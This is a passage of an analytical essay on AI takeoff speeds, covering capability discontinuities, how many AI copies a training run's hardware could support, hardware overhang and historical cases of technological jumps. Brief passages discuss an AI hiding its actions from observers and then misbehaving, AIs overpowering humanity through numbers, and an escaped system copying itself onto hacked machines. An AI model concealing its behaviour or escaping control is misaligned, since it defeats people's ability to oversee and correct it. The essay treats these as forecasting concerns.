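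AI Impacts also raises the possibility that developers already have the one algorithm. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware and making adjustments, which people usually expect to bring steady progress. In that case, intelligence could be as simple as Byrnes says without a jump in capability still to come.

### Why the first version might already be strong

A new technology may start high on an important measure because weaker versions of it don't work at all, as with half a word processor. AI Impacts had heard people say that human-level AI is especially unlikely to come in a working but poor version, but did not understand the reasons well enough to explain them. It objected that humans are themselves a working but imperfect version, and that they did not become far more intelligent soon after reaching their present level. People usually attribute this to the limited size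 of the brain, which would not limit an AI in the same way.

Byrnes argues that a language model gets a good deal of human knowledge simply by copying it, so weak versions are useful early on. A system that learns more like a child has to start from nothing, and hardly anyone will notice it until it can use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. He thinks that by then it will have overcome every obstacle that might have kept it from superintelligence. His example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having a grammatical language to copy.

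The commenter answers that developers do not have to give up imitation just because brains make less use of it. They could train a brain-like system on the best human data and get useful results at an earlier, weaker stage. Byrnes's argument seems most vulnerable here, since companies have good reason to try this.

Byrnes also cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. It took a lot of work to get a self-taught program to the level of a skilled human player, but very little more to get it far beyond that level. AlphaZero's mastery of several games with one method is weaker evidence, since AI Impacts would give much weight to a jump in breadth only if people had already been trying to build one program for many games.

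According to the commenter, AlphaGo Zero, a program closely related to AlphaZero that played only Go, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computation as at hour 15. The commenter estimates that ten times the computation raised AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations of human skill across the human range. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times the computation.

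The commenter expects AI systems that match top human experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held throughout, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times the computation. Computer Go also took many years to pass through the human range, although one late program did so in a day. Whether AI passes human level quickly therefore depends on whether developers reach it through a series of programs or in a single run of one program.

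Uneven skills can also lead to a strong first version, as with self-driving cars. Suppose a job takes five skills, and an AI has twice the human level in four of them but only half in the fifth. It cannot do the job alone. When the fifth skill reaches the human level, the AI can suddenly do the whole job, and it does most parts twice as well as a person.

Yudkowsky applies a version of this to general intelligence. When early humans first became able to think deeply, they could not do exact arithmetic or write code, and a day of practice could not have made them superhuman at Go. An AI that acquired deep general thinking might have all of these abilities from the start. Even if its general thinking were cruder than a chimpanzee's, as Christiano suggests it might be in the first such systems, the system as a whole could be formidable.

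AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another, so if uneven skills regularly caused large jumps, history would contain more of them. It also replies that employers can use AI for only the tasks it does well. That reply is less convincing when the AI is weak at something like long-term judgement, because the value of its other skills depends on it.

### A last missing component

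Yudkowsky argues that a mind, too, may have nearly all the right ingredients and almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees already have perception, memory, practical skills and concepts, and perhaps adding some ability to reflect is enough to produce a human. If developers assembled the same parts in a machine, they could make it a hundred times larger by adding chips, and some of its thoughts might run ten thousand times as fast as a person's.

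Machine-learning researchers see this on a small scale, when a program can fail completely until somebody suggests a standard trick for training it. Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but argues that it doesn't happen to the best systems in the field, because their developers have already tried the easy improvements. His argument holds only if the missing part is the kind of thing developers know to look for.

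Yudkowsky also describes thresholds in an AI's situation. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, since the remaining 5% would expose it, but one that could hide everything might misbehave immediately. The AI's skill at hiding could improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, so an observer who tracked only behaviour would wrongly infer a jump in capability.

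### Routes up to human level and beyond it

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Martin and Eth sort these arguments by whether the jump is up to human-level AI or from human level to well beyond it. They leave aside acceleration from AI improving AI. For a jump up to human level, they consider whether hardware or software is the last requirement to be met.

| Route | What it requires |
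|---|---|
| Up to human level, with hardware last | A little more computation brings far more ability than the earlier trend suggests |
| Up to human level, with software last: few steps left | So few breakthroughs remain that the final one is a large part of the whole |
| Up to human level, with software last: "missing gears" | The final piece makes the existing pieces work together |
| Beyond human level, by overshooting | The first system to reach human level is already far above it, which is likelier if further gains are easy at that point |
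| Beyond human level, through a hardware overhang | Enough spare hardware exists to scale the first system up at once |

A complete simulation of a human brain is the clearest case of missing gears, because a simulation that is 99% finished would probably have far less than 99% of a person's abilities. Byrnes's argument relies mainly on the small number of steps left and on overshooting. Yudkowsky's sketch of a mind without reflection fits the missing-gears route.

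To judge how many breakthroughs remain, Martin and Eth count those so far. They find three major approaches in the history of AI (hand-coded knowledge, search, and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many sizeable advances. They call the remaining breakthroughs "few" if there are at most two new approaches and nine advances. They also assume all breakthroughs are about the same size, which makes the count easier to use but is hard to believe.

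They treat forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon as a sign that few breakthroughs remain, and therefore as support for a jump. This reasoning no longer holds if no breakthroughs remain, because there is no final one to cause a jump. A jump would then depend on whether extra computation starts to bring unusually large gains.

Even that may be hard to see in advance, because capability can stay on trend by one measure while jumping by another. In one of their examples, a larger language model scores 99.9% on a test where a smaller one scored 99%, exactly as the trend predicted. The smaller model could write news articles, but the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company.

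Martin and Eth also summarise the main participants' positions. Yudkowsky expects both a jump around human level and an explosive feedback loop afterwards. Christiano expects the feedback loop but no jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, though he thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange looking for something to bet on and found it surprisingly hard. Both expected weaker systems to come before any very powerful one. They disagreed about whether the weaker systems would arrive years or hours earlier, and about how much those systems would matter. Yudkowsky acknowledged that both of them forecast the near future by extending straight trend lines. One development he could imagine within ten years was a much better version of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model.

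Christiano and Yudkowsky differed most clearly over the economy. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected regulations to keep most useful AI off the market, so that output would stay close to its usual trend until AI abruptly ended the world. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult but did not rule it out.

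Christiano also predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks and would take over AI research gradually. Yudkowsky found it plausible that a powerful prototype would appear before AI had automated much research. When Christiano described trillions of dollars of AI investment and comparable revenue, Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled this out.

Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach something below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that someone whose view allows almost anything cannot later claim to have been right. This is a serious weakness in Yudkowsky's position as a forecast. The position could still be true, since a real threshold might give no early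 sign, but years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against a view that allows so many outcomes.

### What language models have changed

Language models have made Christiano's picture of the years before human-level AI look better than Yudkowsky's. Coding assistants went from nearly useless to helpful to doing whole projects, and by late 2026 companies were using AI widely in AI research. Revenue in Benjamin Todd's figures grows much faster than the yearly doubling Christiano guessed for Codex, but the figures cover a whole industry growing over several years, not a single product that appeared suddenly.

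The effect on the one-algorithm argument is mixed. A fairly simple method covers an enormous range of tasks, which favours the idea that intelligence has a simple core. But developers found the method years before it reached human level, and they have improved it in public ever since. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists about six landmarks on the way to current models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and the gaps between them have become much shorter. Step-by-step reasoning is the closest thing so far to a missing component, because it made existing language models much better at hard problems. Epoch AI's finding of a one-off jump and a steeper trend afterwards suggests that a new component can push the best systems above their previous trend, although this one did not take them straight to human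 level.

In 2021, Yudkowsky called the generality of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, "weirdly shallow", and thought that something deeper was still to be found. He also allowed that dangerous AI might be developed during an investment boom, with many companies making small improvements, but even then he expected discontinuous behaviour at the end. His view is therefore compatible with the success of language models, but he did not predict it.

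Byrnes has kept to his position more firmly. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Liron pressed him on AI agents that could do hours of programming alone, and Byrnes said he supposed their power would have surprised him. He now regrets saying that language models would plateau, because a chess program can keep getting better at chess forever without learning anything else. He still thinks that language models will never have some human abilities, and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

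AI systems solved several well-known open problems in mathematics during 2026, which makes that last claim much harder to defend, at least in that field. But proofs are easy to check, so developers can train AI on large numbers of problems with clear right answers. In 2025 Byrnes proposed a different test, in which an AI would have to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Success there depends on years of slow and ambiguous feedback, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about whether an AI could pass.

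Byrnes also says it matters little to him whether people or language models discover the new algorithm, because the dangerous period begins afterwards. But it does affect the size of the jump, because the better language models are when a new kind of AI appears, the less it would add to the best ability available. If language models are already close to human level by then, a capability index might show only a modest step, though the step could be larger on tasks they had never managed.

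The same event could look much larger on a measure of efficiency. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability had been falling threefold every year, and a new algorithm suddenly cut it a thousandfold. That would be a little over six years of progress at once, still below the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it reports a discontinuity.

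## The case for a jump in numbers and hardware use

Even if the first human-level system is barely better than the one before it, millions of copies could be at work within days. Copying software costs almost nothing, and training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. A company that has just finished training therefore already has enough machines to run a very large number of copies.

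Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version of this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He supposed that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computation used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, but the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply into the billions.

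### From one training run to a million copies

The same calculation is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds. Its machines perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. The model has 10^11 active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so one copy producing 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations a second.

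number of copies = (1.2 × 10^19) ÷ 10^13 ≈ 1.2 million

The number is so large because training requires processing an enormous amount of text quickly. To finish in 100 days, these machines have to process about 19 million tokens a second, and each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in running the model. So once training is over, the same machines could produce about 58 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies.

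The result depends heavily on the size of the model. *Counting AGIs*, which compares several estimates of this kind, describes a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. With 10^26 operations, that rule gives a model about nine times as large as the one above, and the machines could run only about 130,000 copies. But under the same rule, using more computation for training leads to more copies. If training computation grows a hundredfold, the model becomes ten times as large and is trained on ten times as much text. The machines are then a hundred times as fast and each copy needs ten times as much computation, so they can run ten times as many copies. Davidson used this reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it, each producing ten tokens a second, with 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one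 after.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also estimates in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects about a million superintelligent copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of the leading company's computing power.

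### How quickly the number shrinks

The calculation covers only arithmetic. Chips often do arithmetic more slowly when running a model than when training it, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the machines in the example reached only a quarter of their training speed, they could run 300,000 copies instead of 1.2 million.

Agents that work on long tasks also need memory for everything they have read so far. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how many such agents the world's AI chips could serve at once. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, this capacity grew 4.6-fold, while raw arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips improved more in memory and in communication with each other than in arithmetic. Even a measure that allows for memory can overstate real output. In a test with a real model, one recent chip achieved only about half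 its modelled output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same work.

It is also unclear how many copies amount to one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would be equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Other researchers divide the available computation by an estimate of how much a human brain performs, which gives about 100,000.

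These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, but they show how uncertain the calculation is, even for a model that people were using every day. Estimates for future hardware are just as sensitive to the choice of model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) found that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one.

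The number of copies falls most sharply if the system is only human-level when it does a lot of computation on each task. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer or make many attempts, which is called inference scaling. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example, 1.2 million copies making 100 attempts at everything would do the work of 12,000. If the machines also ran at a quarter of their training speed, that would fall to 3,000. Equivalently, there are still 1.2 million copies, but each is 100 times slower and may no longer be faster than a person.

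The number of copies therefore depends on how the developer reached human level. Ord suggests a rule of thumb that using ten times the computation per task has about the same effect as using five times the training computation. A hundredfold increase per task is then equivalent to 25 times the training computation. Suppose two companies have the model in the example, which is not yet human-level. The first trains a successor with 25 times the computation in the same 100 days, using machines that are 25 times as fast. The successor is five times as large, so the company can run about 6 million copies. The second keeps the old model and spends 100 times as much computation on each task, so it can handle 12,000 tasks at a time. Both reach the same level, but the first company has 500 times as many workers.

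The rule is only approximate, because many ways of using extra computation stop helping after a while, and the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A developer can also use a thousand times the usual computation on a hard proof and no extra on a routine letter, so the same system could be plentiful for some work and scarce for other work.

Inference scaling also affects the price of using AI. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do some programming tasks for $1 to $10 that would cost $50 to $100 if a person did them. If the AI needed 100 attempts at a task, the task would cost $100 to $1,000, and few employers would want to use AI for it. Heavy use of AI is already expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would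 cost $600,000. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study the systems, and world leaders could see demonstrations, before the systems had much effect on society.

High running costs may not last long, because developers can train a new model to imitate the old one's output after a lot of thinking. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a slow search to choose its moves, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the results of the search directly. After many rounds, the program's first guess was very strong. More generally, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a system that is 100 times too expensive would become affordable in less than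 two years. The number of copies would grow extremely fast during that time, but it would not jump within days.

### What the machines were doing before

AI Impacts has a more basic objection, which applies even if running costs are low. Almost every product, especially software, is much cheaper to copy than to develop, yet large jumps are rare.

According to AI Impacts, this is because a new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that also exists in many copies. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers. But those computers already have a player that is nearly as good, so little changes on each one and people are in no hurry to switch. Similarly, copies of a human-level system would mostly replace copies of an AI that was not quite human-level.

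AI Impacts, writing some years before today's AI agents, allowed for one exception. It agreed that if someone had developed human-level AI at that time, the software would have been far better than whatever the world's computers were running. It might have spread quickly to a great deal of hardware, and there would have been a discontinuity. However, such a system would already have been a huge jump in capability, which copying could have amplified but not created.

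In a more specific version of the argument, people tend to think that finding a workable design takes much more computation than training one system, which takes much more than running it. When the search succeeds, there should therefore be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts again replies that these copies would only replace somewhat worse software, unless the search found something much better than usual. It is less confident here that it has understood what other people find convincing.

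Suppose the machines run a million copies of the old system, each doing 90% as much useful work as a copy of the new one. Replacing every old copy with a new one raises the total work done by 11%. The number of human-level systems goes from zero to a million, but any measure that starts at zero makes a similar jump when it first rises. If each old copy did only 10% as much work as a new one, the total would rise tenfold. The objection is right as long as the machines are already running something nearly as good.

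The machines that train a new model are not running the old one, so when training ends they could run new copies without replacing any old ones. This seems to be a real but small gap in the objection that new copies would only replace old ones. *Counting AGIs* cites research by Epoch AI which found that companies do best to divide their computation about equally between training and running models. A company that stopped training could then run twice as many copies. If its capacity had been growing 4.6-fold a year, this doubling would put it only five or six months ahead of trend. A company with serious rivals would probably want to start training the next model straight away.

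The old system could also be nearly as capable but far less useful. If a project has 100 steps that all have to go right, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. An improvement from 95% to 99% would add four percentage points on a test of single steps, while a million copies would finish about 60 times as many projects. AI Impacts could fairly say that the jump is in what each copy can finish and that copying only multiplies it. But people who looked only at the single-step test would not have expected the jump. In practice, it would be smaller because people or other AIs can catch mistakes.

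Finally, the new system may be no better than the old one but much cheaper to run. If a company cuts the cost of running its model to a tenth, it can run ten times as many copies on the same machines. This is the clearest way for numbers to jump without a jump in capability, but it still depends on a jump in running costs. Those costs have been falling so quickly that a sudden tenfold cut would be less than a year's progress.

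### Hardware overhang

All of this would matter more if there were a large hardware overhang, meaning many spare machines when the software arrived. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, developers could use the spare hardware to run many copies of the system or to run it faster. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher, says they could also train larger models. An overhang could therefore lead to a jump in capability, although that would take another training run.

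Language models arrived in a world with a compute overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Those factories could easily switch to AI designs. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but this took years because companies still had to make most of the chips.

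By 2026 there was much less idle hardware to take over. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* expects scarcity to raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. But a lot of hardware still runs other kinds of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. If a human-level system displaced everything else, these companies could have three to five times as much hardware. Even a fivefold rise is about one year's growth at the rate of 4.6-fold a year. The companies would also have to buy or rent the machines from owners who have their own plans for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry, so the share left to take over shrinks each year.

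Governments could create a new overhang by limiting the use of AI while factories kept making chips. With capacity growing 4.6-fold a year, a two-year freeze would leave room for 21 times as many copies when it ended. AI Impacts' formula would not count this jump as a discontinuity, since it would only bring the number back to trend. Karnofsky thinks limiting use could also be dangerous, because if human-level AI used only a small part of the world's hardware, a single escaped system could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines and face little competition for them.

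The largest overhang would come from an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, which could run a human-level AI on one gaming chip. The graphics chips made in a single year before ChatGPT could then run up to 100 million copies. Nobody could use all these chips at once, because they are scattered among homes and offices, but the shortage of chips in data centres would hardly matter. AI Impacts would also agree most readily in this case that numbers could jump, because the algorithm would be a huge advance in efficiency.

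### Many mediocre AIs may come first

Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, starts from the same fact as Karnofsky but reaches a different conclusion. In *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, he argues that if developers can run so many copies of any model they can afford to train, AI should become important well before each copy is as good as a person.

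He supposed that the world would use a quarter of its graphics and AI chips, or about 10^21 operations a second at the time, to train a model for a year. He calculated that the same hardware could then produce at least 23 million tokens a second. A bigger training run would allow more tokens a second. If human-level AI needed a much smaller run, plenty of other hardware would be left to run it on.

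Epoch AI counted roughly 10,000 people at frontier AI companies in 2025. At 23 million tokens a second, AI would produce 2,300 tokens for every second that one of them worked. It could match their total contribution to AI research even if each token were worth only 1/2,300 of a second of human thought. When AI first contributes more to research than people do, its average token should therefore still be much less valuable than a second of a researcher's time.

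The system would make up the difference by thinking for a long time, dividing problems among many copies, or producing many solutions and choosing the best. To a user, it might look like one very clever AI. Finnveden thinks relying on these methods could make early systems safer, since people can usually follow and check each small step in the reasoning. He expects the harder safety problems to arrive soon afterwards, so the advantage matters mainly if people use the time well.

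If Finnveden is right, the slightly worse system in AI Impacts' reply will exist in large numbers, and weaker AI doing valuable work will already fill the available hardware by the time a human-level system is ready. A calculation by Davidson, reported in *Counting AGIs*, supports this. He supposed that training human-level AI takes 10^36 operations and that running one copy takes 10^16 operations per second. The amount of computation used for training could then run about 3 trillion copies for a year. Davidson concluded that in this case human-level AI would probably arrive much sooner, because developers could train a smaller model and give it far more computation per task. They would not wait for trillions of human-level workers if they could get the same work done earlier with worse ones.

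This applies the competition argument for continuous progress to the number of AI systems. The more workers one training run would create, the more reason developers have to use the surplus early. The first human-level systems should then be few and expensive, as Ord suggests, and become numerous as their costs fall.

Finnveden acknowledges that his argument depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will dominate AI research until AI understands what it is doing, and then AI will surpass them by a huge margin. As Tadepalli's objection implies, a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would.

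Even good workers cannot always divide a job among themselves. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a million copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. To exceed that limit, each copy would have to work faster, so the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei describes may matter as much as the millions of copies.

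The evidence so far favours Finnveden's picture, at least for work that is easy to divide or check. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that AI agents on one large platform were using about five times as many tokens as people in August 2026. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text they had read before, so that ratio greatly overstates how much more work they did. But it does mean that the systems a human-level AI would replace are already in use. A large jump in useful work would have to come from jobs that these systems cannot do, however many copies work on them.

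### One arrival on six measures

Suppose a company uses half its machines to run a million copies of its best model and the other half to train a successor, which turns out to be the first human-level system. The successor's capability is on trend. Each copy needs as much hardware as a copy of the old model, which does 90% as much useful work. As soon as training ends, the company puts the successor on every machine. Total useful work rises from the equivalent of 0.9 million copies of the successor to 2 million. The table shows how this event would look on each measure.

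| Measure | In the example | Does it jump, and on what assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level systems | From zero to 2 million | Yes, if running costs are low. If each task takes 100 attempts, they can do only as much as 20,000 |
| AI systems of any kind | From 1 million to 2 million | It doubles, but only because the company stops training. Otherwise it stays the same |
| Share of the company's hardware running AI | From half to all | Yes, if training does not count as running AI. If it does, the share was already 100% |
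| Total useful work | From 0.9 million to 2 million units | It slightly more than doubles. It rises far more if the old model could not finish whole jobs, and less if copies cannot divide the work |
| Capability score | One step, in line with past progress | No. It jumps only if the new model itself is far ahead of trend |
| Revenue | Depends on customers | It could about double if buyers are waiting and prices hold. It rises gradually if they adopt slowly, or less if extra supply lowers prices |

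## What the history of technology shows

Most claims about how often technologies jump come from AI Impacts' investigation. In its cases, a single invention often jumped on one measure and stayed close to trend on another, and in this one respect the cases resemble the imagined arrival of human-level AI. The number of jumps depends heavily on who picks the inventions and measures.

### How AI Impacts found its cases

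AI Impacts (2019) first gathered around ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused abrupt progress. These came from Facebook, Quora, private conversations, a public bounty and a search of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers had not finished investigating about fifty of them. For the rest, they chose measures with usable historical figures, worked out a past trend for each, and noted every advance that came at least ten years ahead of that trend. A researcher then judged which of these advances were robust, meaning clearly off trend.

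The collection covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. (Grace's summary gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 later.) AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred years. Only 14 of the 39 were also robust. Ten events account for all 14, because one event can show up in several trends.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. On average, such jumps made up about 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had any. They were rare, at roughly one per trend per thousand years.

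The 32% is an upper bound because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, so they did not try to draw a representative sample. However, they examined some trends only for a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would have lowered the figure.

The data are also thin. The researchers kept finding errors and expect that more remain, though Grace would be surprised if corrections changed more than three entries in the list of ten events. Grace's own judgement of which jumps are robust matters more, since it removes 25 of the 39 large ones. Such a judgement seems hard to avoid, because many of the 88 discontinuities may come from fitting the wrong curve. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were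 about half as likely to have one.

### What caused the ten largest jumps

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten events. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the ten are not fully independent of one another.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
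| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
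| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Aeroplanes were already fast when they gained the range to cross the Atlantic. With missiles, a jump in crossing speed was even harder to avoid, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The Soviet R-7 flew at about 10,000 knots, and missiles of its kind cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Germany had been launching slower rockets since the early 1940s, but they could not have set a more modest transatlantic record first because they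 were too slow to cross the ocean.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose AI works 50 times as fast as a person but cannot yet do a certain 50-hour job well enough to be acceptable. On the day its work becomes good enough, the time needed for that job falls from 50 hours to one, even if its speed and quality have both improved gradually.

Telegraph lines already worked on land, but a transatlantic cable also had to reach all the way across before it could carry any messages. Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year jump applies only to short messages. The cable failed within weeks. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind it, then struggled for years to raise money for another, so the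 date of the second jump depended largely on investors' confidence.

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. Nuclear weapons then used a new source of energy, and Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend and more than 3,000 years ahead of the other trends it tried.

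AI Impacts thinks the size of this jump comes from the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy. People often attribute it instead to the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky uses as a model for AI that improves AI. The threshold explains why a bomb with too little material fizzles, but not why a working bomb was so far ahead of earlier explosives. The bomb is therefore a better precedent for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm than for existing methods suddenly reaching a critical point.

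There is only weak evidence that the bomb was a jump in a technical measure without being one in value, though it is also a standard example of this. In 2014 dollars, each early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 with development included. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy. The figures for conventional explosives exclude the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts did not have a longer series of prices, so it could not measure any discontinuity in cost. Explosive power per dollar also leaves out much of what governments were paying for, such as the ability to destroy a city with one aircraft.

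**Unusual ambitions.** The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East. It had about six times the volume of any other ship, but its owners never filled its holds. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), its American voyage earned $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected.

AI Impacts had no long record of ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The warships' tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, fits a hyperbola better than an exponential curve. On an exponential curve, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend, but on the hyperbola it was 11 years ahead. No ship launched that year could have had a longer lead, whatever its size, because the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. In *Discontinuous progress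 in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead looked at how long it took for the ship to be surpassed. Nobody built a longer one until 1899, which makes the *Great Eastern* 41 years early in length.

Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten the people of Paris from 75 miles away. It sent shells 25 miles up, but they were small and inaccurate, and the barrel needed frequent replacement. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. Few people were competing on altitude or size, so neither this gun nor Brunel's ship is strong evidence against the argument from competition. An AI company could likewise train a model far larger than any other without making it much more useful.

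The George Washington Bridge is harder to dismiss as an extravagance. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that a longer deck needs less stiffness for its length, and made the deck about 350 times as long as it was thick, when 60 times was usual. The bridge connects New York City with New Jersey and became the busiest motor bridge in the world, so a very long span was also unusually valuable there.

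### Jumps and changes of pace

The superconductor in the table was the start of a faster trend. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year since 1911, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. A related material reached more than 90 kelvin the next year, and others reached about 125 by 1988. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times the old one.

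The pyramids also brought a brief burst of progress in building height. The record for the tallest structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser raised it to 62.5 metres, and four more pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this relationship as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

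Part of the relationship may come from gaps in the records. Suppose a measure that has been rising by one unit a year starts rising by 20, and nobody records a new figure for ten years. The next figure is 200 units higher. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a 190-year discontinuity, although the measure rose steadily throughout the decade. Book production is probably an example, because the data come only every fifty or a hundred years. AI Impacts' estimates show several jumps, but the clearer effect of the printing press was that output began to double every 43 years instead of every 104.

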